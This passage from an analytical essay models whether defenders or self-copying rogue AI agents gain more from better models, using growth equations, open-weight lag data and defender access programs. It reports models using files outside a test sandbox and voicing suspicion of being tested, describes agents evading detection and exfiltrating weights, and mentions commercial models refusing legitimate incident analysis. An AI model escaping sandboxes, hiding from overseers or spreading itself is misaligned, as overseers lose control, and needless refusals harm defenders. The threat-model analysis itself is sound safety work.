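| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on the same components |

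The equal numbers don't show that offense and defense are balanced, because some of these advantages matter far more than others. Lohn does not declare an overall winner and calls his assessments preliminary. He wrote with human attackers in mind, and several of his arguments change when the attacker is a population of AI agents.

Computing resources may be the defenders' largest advantage. Lohn points out that defenders can run powerful models on their own hardware, while an intruder has to use a small model on the victim's machine or send data elsewhere and risk detection. Rogue agents would face this problem constantly, because they need computing power to run at all. Defenders can also change their systems to exploit it, for example by holding large file transfers until a person approves them, which would slow an agent copying its model weights. But these measures don't address flaws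 that agents find by studying open-source code on hardware that defenders don't control.

Defenders' other advantages look weaker against rogue agents. Defenders outnumber human attackers, but agents could copy themselves. Fear of retaliation restrains some governments and fear of arrest restrains some criminals, but neither fear would necessarily restrain an AI agent.

Some of the attackers' advantages weaken too. An agent that has to pay for its computing power can't always wait for the best moment to act. Companies are easy to find because they need customers, but the targets in the hunt for hidden agents are the agents themselves, which are hard to find. Shared weaknesses harm both sides, since copies of one agent may all fall for the same trick.

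Reliability requirements and bureaucracy would still favor rogue agents. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed computers and grounded flights, so defenders have good reason to test an automated hunter before they let it shut down programs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there is no standard way to assure the quality of AI tools, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors, while attackers have no such constraint. Defenders also have more to lose, since a hospital may have to cancel operations if its security software fails, while an agent whose trick fails loses at most itself.

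### Measuring the balance by costs and benefits

Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, disputes the common claim that cyberspace as a whole favors offense. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2016), she argues that any measure of the balance must include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, her shorter version for policymakers from International Security, defines the balance as the benefit of offense minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defense minus its cost. She argues that the balance makes sense only for a specific operation between specific adversaries.

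Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Much of the attackers' spending went to intelligence, because they had to learn how Iran's engineers ran their centrifuges, and such knowledge often isn't stored on a computer. She attributes most of offense's apparent advantage to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management.

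Healey thinks that Stuxnet is a poor guide to ordinary attacks and compares generalizing from it to studying the car industry through Rolls-Royce. He is more concerned with attacks that reach many victims through one weakness. A serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, became public in 2021 and left hundreds of millions of devices exposed. Healey's scale is the right one for a population of rogue agents, because agents that lose one network can survive in another. Slayton's method still works at that scale if the operation being measured is the survival of the whole population.

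Her method also shows how defenders could succeed without finding every agent. Suppose a rogue agent earns $30 a day and pays $20 for computing power. It can spend up to $10 a day on avoiding detection before it runs at a loss. If new defenses raised the cost of avoiding detection to $15 a day, the agent would eventually run out of money, even if nobody had noticed it. This would work better against agents on rented computers, because an agent on a hijacked machine pays no hosting bill.

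Defenders may also lack a financial reason to stop agents that mostly harm others. A hosting company that would have to spend $300 to investigate an agent doing $50 of damage may sensibly ignore it, even if the agent's copies could later cost other companies millions. Healey recommends defenses that protect many systems at once, such as Windows Update, partly because attackers spread their costs over many victims. A shared detector could be worth building even if no single company would save enough to pay for it. Defenders could spend far more than the agents do and still keep pace, as long as the agent population doesn't grow.

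## Which side gains more from a better model that both can use

Whether a new AI model helps rogue agents or defenders more depends on how much it improves each side's work and on who can use it first.

### How large an advantage the agents would need

In the growth equation, a population's net growth per agent is κ*q* − μ. Suppose a better model multiplies the agents' chance of success by *a* and, by making them harder to find, divides the removal rate by *e*. Defenders use the same model to harden their systems, which divides the agents' chance of success by *h*, and to improve detection, which multiplies the removal rate by *d*. Net growth per agent becomes:

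κ*q* × *a*/*h* − μ × *d*/*e*

This is above zero, and the population grows, when:

*ae*/(*hd*) > μ/(κ*q*)

The left side is the agents' combined gain relative to the defenders' combined gain. The right side is the defenders' margin before the new model appeared. Suppose that each success adds two agents, 5 per cent of daily attempts succeed, and defenders remove 20 per cent of the agents a day. The margin is 0.2/(2 × 0.05) = 2, so the agents would have to gain more than twice as much as the defenders before their population started to grow. If the population had been stable, the margin would be 1, and the agents would only have to gain more than the defenders.

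The table shows what different improvements would do to this population:

| What the new model changes | *ae*/(*hd*) | Net growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −10% |
| Doubles all four factors | 1 | −10% |
| Raises the agents' success and evasion by half each | 2.25 | +1.7% |
| Quadruples the agents' success | 4 | +20% |
| Quadruples the agents' evasion | 4 | +5% |
| Doubles hardening | 0.5 | −15% |
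| Doubles detection | 0.5 | −30% |

The ratio alone determines whether the population grows, but the speed of growth depends on which factor changes. Agents that got better at breaking in would double their number in about four days. Agents that got better at hiding would take about two weeks, which gives defenders more time to respond. Better detection also shrinks this population faster than better hardening does.

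Small advantages can compound over several models. If each new model helped the agents 15 per cent more than it helped the defenders, five models would erase a twofold lead held by the defenders. If the difference were 5 per cent, it would take fifteen models.

Large jumps are also possible. In Palisade's replication test, *a* was about 14 over the nine months between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. With a margin of 2, defenders would have needed a combined improvement of about seven to cancel it, or roughly 2.7 each in hardening and detection. But the test used the same servers throughout, so it could not measure how much defenders would have gained from these models.

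The formula also leaves out new escapes, which a better model might make rarer. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

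### The access lead

The two sides may not get a given level of capability at the same time. The release delay is the time between its release to defenders and the moment rogue agents can use it. The deployment delay is the time defenders take to put it to work after they get it. Defenders' access lead is the difference:

access lead = release delay − deployment delay

For agents that rely on open-weight models, the release delay is roughly the time these models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested hacking skills directly. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June,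 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results bear on *a* much more than on *e*.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates, including a newer one for hacking skills:

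| What the researchers compared | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability of models that fit on consumer graphics cards (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | A year or less |

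It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing or widening. The lag AISI found in hacking skills is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap in general capability as slightly wider than in October 2025. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking skills that two closed models made in April 2026.

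The deployment delay varies much more than the release delay. With a four-month release delay, a software company that puts a new model to work within a month is three months ahead of the agents. An organization that takes six months is two months behind them, and a hospital that takes a year is eight months behind. Agents that could run only on household computers would wait longer for upgrades, so the organization that takes six months might be up to six months ahead of them.

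A delay that was harmless to defenders when models improved slowly may become harmful if models improve faster. Suppose all four factors double every *T* months and defenders are *L* months behind. The agents' two factors are each ahead by 2^(*L*/*T*), so the ratio *ae*/(*hd*) is 2^(2*L*/*T*). With a margin of 2, the population grows if *L* is more than half of *T*. If the factors doubled every six months, defenders who were two months behind would still shrink the population, but by about 3 per cent a day instead of 10. If they doubled every four months, the population would hold steady, and any faster progress would make it grow. Nobody has measured *T* for these factors.

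If defenders get a better model first, the flaws they fix during that lead stay fixed when the agents get an equally good one. A lead in detection is less durable, because agents with the new model may find ways around detectors that worked against the old one.

### Stolen models and new open-weight models

An agent that escaped with the weights of a laboratory's best model would not have to wait for the model's release. It might even have a better model than most defenders, because developers use models internally before they release them. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models behind the July attack included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents never had their own copy of the weights, but the attack shows that agents can use a model before outside defenders can.

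A stolen frontier model starts level with the frontier but falls behind as newer models are released. After four months, new open-weight models would be about as good. After a year, agents still running the stolen model would be twelve months behind the frontier, while agents that kept switching to the best open-weight model would be about four months behind. If defenders took six months to deploy each new model, the first population would be six months behind them and the second about two months ahead. A stolen model would therefore be most dangerous in its first months, but a population that could change models would be a more lasting problem. A population that started with a stolen model might also switch later.

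A stolen model could improve with further training. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's claim that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that follows a model's initial training. Its developers did not need to build a new model from scratch. They had the hardware and staff for this work, but rogue agents would have to find a large amount of computing power without attracting attention.

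Switching models can also be difficult for a rogue agent. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so most hijacked machines could not run it. The agent might distrust a successor with different weights. Refusals would probably not be a major obstacle, since AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

Agents that pay for computing power might prefer a cheaper model to a better one. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. For the price of one Opus run, an agent could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not get as far into the network, but for a population that relies on easy targets, more attempts could make up for a lower success rate.

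Defenders also benefit from each open-weight release, because they can build their test agents on the same model and adjust their detectors. Some might even start early. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights. They could test a detector in that period, but it is hardly enough time to patch a hospital's computers.

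### Which defenders get the best models first

Anthropic and OpenAI now release their strongest hacking models to selected defenders before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. By June it was expanding the program (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In August it added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product, Claude Security, and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

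OpenAI's program, Daybreak, gained a second, higher tier in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. The first users were selected customers in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which covers authorized attacks on a customer's own systems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion program to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services that could not otherwise afford it.

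A defender with access to a model may still be unable to use it for some tasks, as Hugging Face found in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort security alerts, then tried to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune reports that a later account named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

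The investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards.

Those investigators had a negative access lead. Some of the agents they investigated ran on a model available only inside OpenAI, while the investigators had to use one that AISI placed four to seven months behind the best public models. Refusals like these lower *d* in the formula but not *a* or *e*, because agents running an open-weight model have no provider to refuse them. The older model was still good enough for the investigation. Reconstructing an attack from a log may take less skill than carrying it out. If so, being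 a few months behind would harm investigators less than the calculation suggests.

Developers have since tried to reduce the problem. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. Defenders can also apply for verified access to Mythos, though an organization that applies only once it is under attack may get it too late. Complaints continue, however, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think the limits on Daybreak's lower tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

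### What happens when one model does both jobs

The best way to compare *a* with *h* would be to give the same model both jobs, on the same software and with the same budget, and then repeat the test with a better model. The Firefox browser offers a rough version of this comparison, because researchers have used several recent models both to find its flaws and to attack them:

| Job | Model | Result |
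|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws to fix | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of them severe (Anthropic) |
| Finding flaws to fix | Claude Mythos Preview | Helped Mozilla fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months |
| Finding flaws to fix | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 previously unknown severe flaws |
| Turning fixes into attacks | Claude Mythos Preview | Working exploits for 8 of 18 recent fixes (Anthropic) |
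| Turning fixes into attacks | GLM-5.3 | Working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each |

The count of Mozilla's fixes comes from CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the model and better techniques for directing the models and filtering out their mistakes. Defenders who have not used these models before need time to develop such techniques, which adds to their deployment delay.

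The last two rows of the table show that fixing a flaw can help attackers. A published fix reveals where the flaw was, though working this out from the fix used to require scarce experts. Epoch's test with GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, so even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a while. Better models therefore raise *h* for people who have the update and *a* against people who do not. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of fixed bugs private for several months to protect users who are slow to update, but that helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

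Defenders do not seem close to finding nearly every flaw in Firefox. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", but also that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 89.6 per cent. If attackers and defenders both moved from the lower rate to the higher one in the earlier example with 20 flaws, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw that defenders had missed would fall only from 96 to 86 per cent.

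Another of Anthropic's claims is more encouraging for defenders. An unnamed security firm told the company that other leading models had all missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. At least one of those models had therefore found each of the rest, and this overlap helps defenders. Defenders without the newest model, however, would miss flaws that only it can find.

Repair is also becoming more automated. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, the competing systems patched about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found. In 2026, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and to prepare patches. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. International Business Times Australia notes that OpenAI's results have had little independent verification.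 A proposed patch also protects users only after maintainers accept it and users install it.

These tests measure how well models find, exploit and fix flaws, which is only half of the formula. They don't measure how much better agents become at hiding or how much better defenders become at finding those agents. In the illustration, doubling detection shrinks the population twice as fast as doubling hardening, so the unmeasured half could easily decide the outcome.

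### Why defenders might gain more

Defenders can spend far more on running models than rogue agents can. OpenAI says it is devoting significant computing power to finding and patching flaws in open-source software for free. Agents that depended on stolen machines or small jobs would struggle to match that.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) gives the best reply to this argument. Older security tools needed little computing power, but the strongest AI models cost a lot to run, and they do better when they run for longer. Defenders may not be able to afford to run them on all their systems, while attackers can pick one part to examine. If a thorough check cost $1,000 per program, defenders with 10,000 programs would have to spend $10 million. An agent could check ten of them for $10,000 and would need only one usable flaw.

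Withers' argument is weaker when many organizations share the same software, because one search for flaws then protects them all. If ten million computers installed the fixes from OpenAI's $1.2 million Linux project, the cost would be 12 cents per computer. After Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. The argument applies best to programs a company has written for itself, since nobody else has a reason to check them.

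Early access is a further advantage, but some commentators doubt it will last. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) says Western cybersecurity agencies already think nobody can restrict AI's offensive skills to well-meaning users. That is probably right in the long run, but a delay of several months is still valuable. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Epoch still placed it six to seven months behind the frontier in October.

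### Why defenders might gain less

Withers also counts the damage caused by mistakes as an advantage for attackers. The risk of such damage makes defenders take longer to deploy a new model, because a factory owner will want to test it before letting it shut down programs by itself.

But defenders can start with jobs where mistakes do little harm. A model that reports a nonexistent flaw wastes a reviewer's time but shuts nothing down. Mistakes can also do serious harm to rogue agents, because one clumsy break-in may expose a whole lineage.

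The more serious problem is that most organizations will not use the new models quickly, or at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. In a UK government survey the paper cites, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

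Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Skilled human attackers were scarce and many companies were not worth their time, so most weak targets escaped attack. AI makes each attack cheaper, and rogue agents could copy themselves to create more attackers. Companies also tend to spend more on security only after an attack. By then, the agents may have used the companies' machines to spread.

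Weak organizations greatly reduce the average value of *h*. Suppose a new model lets the 32 per cent of businesses with a policy of applying updates promptly cut the agents' success rate against them to a tenth of its previous level, while the others do nothing. Agents that chose businesses at random would still succeed 71 per cent as often as before (0.32 × 0.1 + 0.68), so *h* would be about 1.4 instead of 10. If the agents could recognize the weak businesses and attacked only those, the improvement elsewhere would not slow them, and *h* would be 1.

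Suppliers can solve part of this problem for their customers. A small business that keeps its email and files with a large cloud company benefits from that company's security staff, and it needs no policy to receive automatic updates. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection reaches customers this way, but note that many also run software of their own that no supplier will patch. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, think AI might let such organizations write the missing patches themselves, but warn that customers who patch software without the vendor's approval may introduce errors and raise questions of liability.

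The best reply is that suitable hardware is scarce. A dentist's ten-year-old computer may have dozens of open flaws, and an agent could steal passwords from it, but it cannot run a model with 320 billion parameters. Many of the machines that can are in data centers, whose operators are more likely to have security staff and early access to new models. For agents that need such hardware, the data centers' *h* and *d* matter most, so slow adoption by dentists matters less. This protection may not last long, because Epoch estimates that models for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year.
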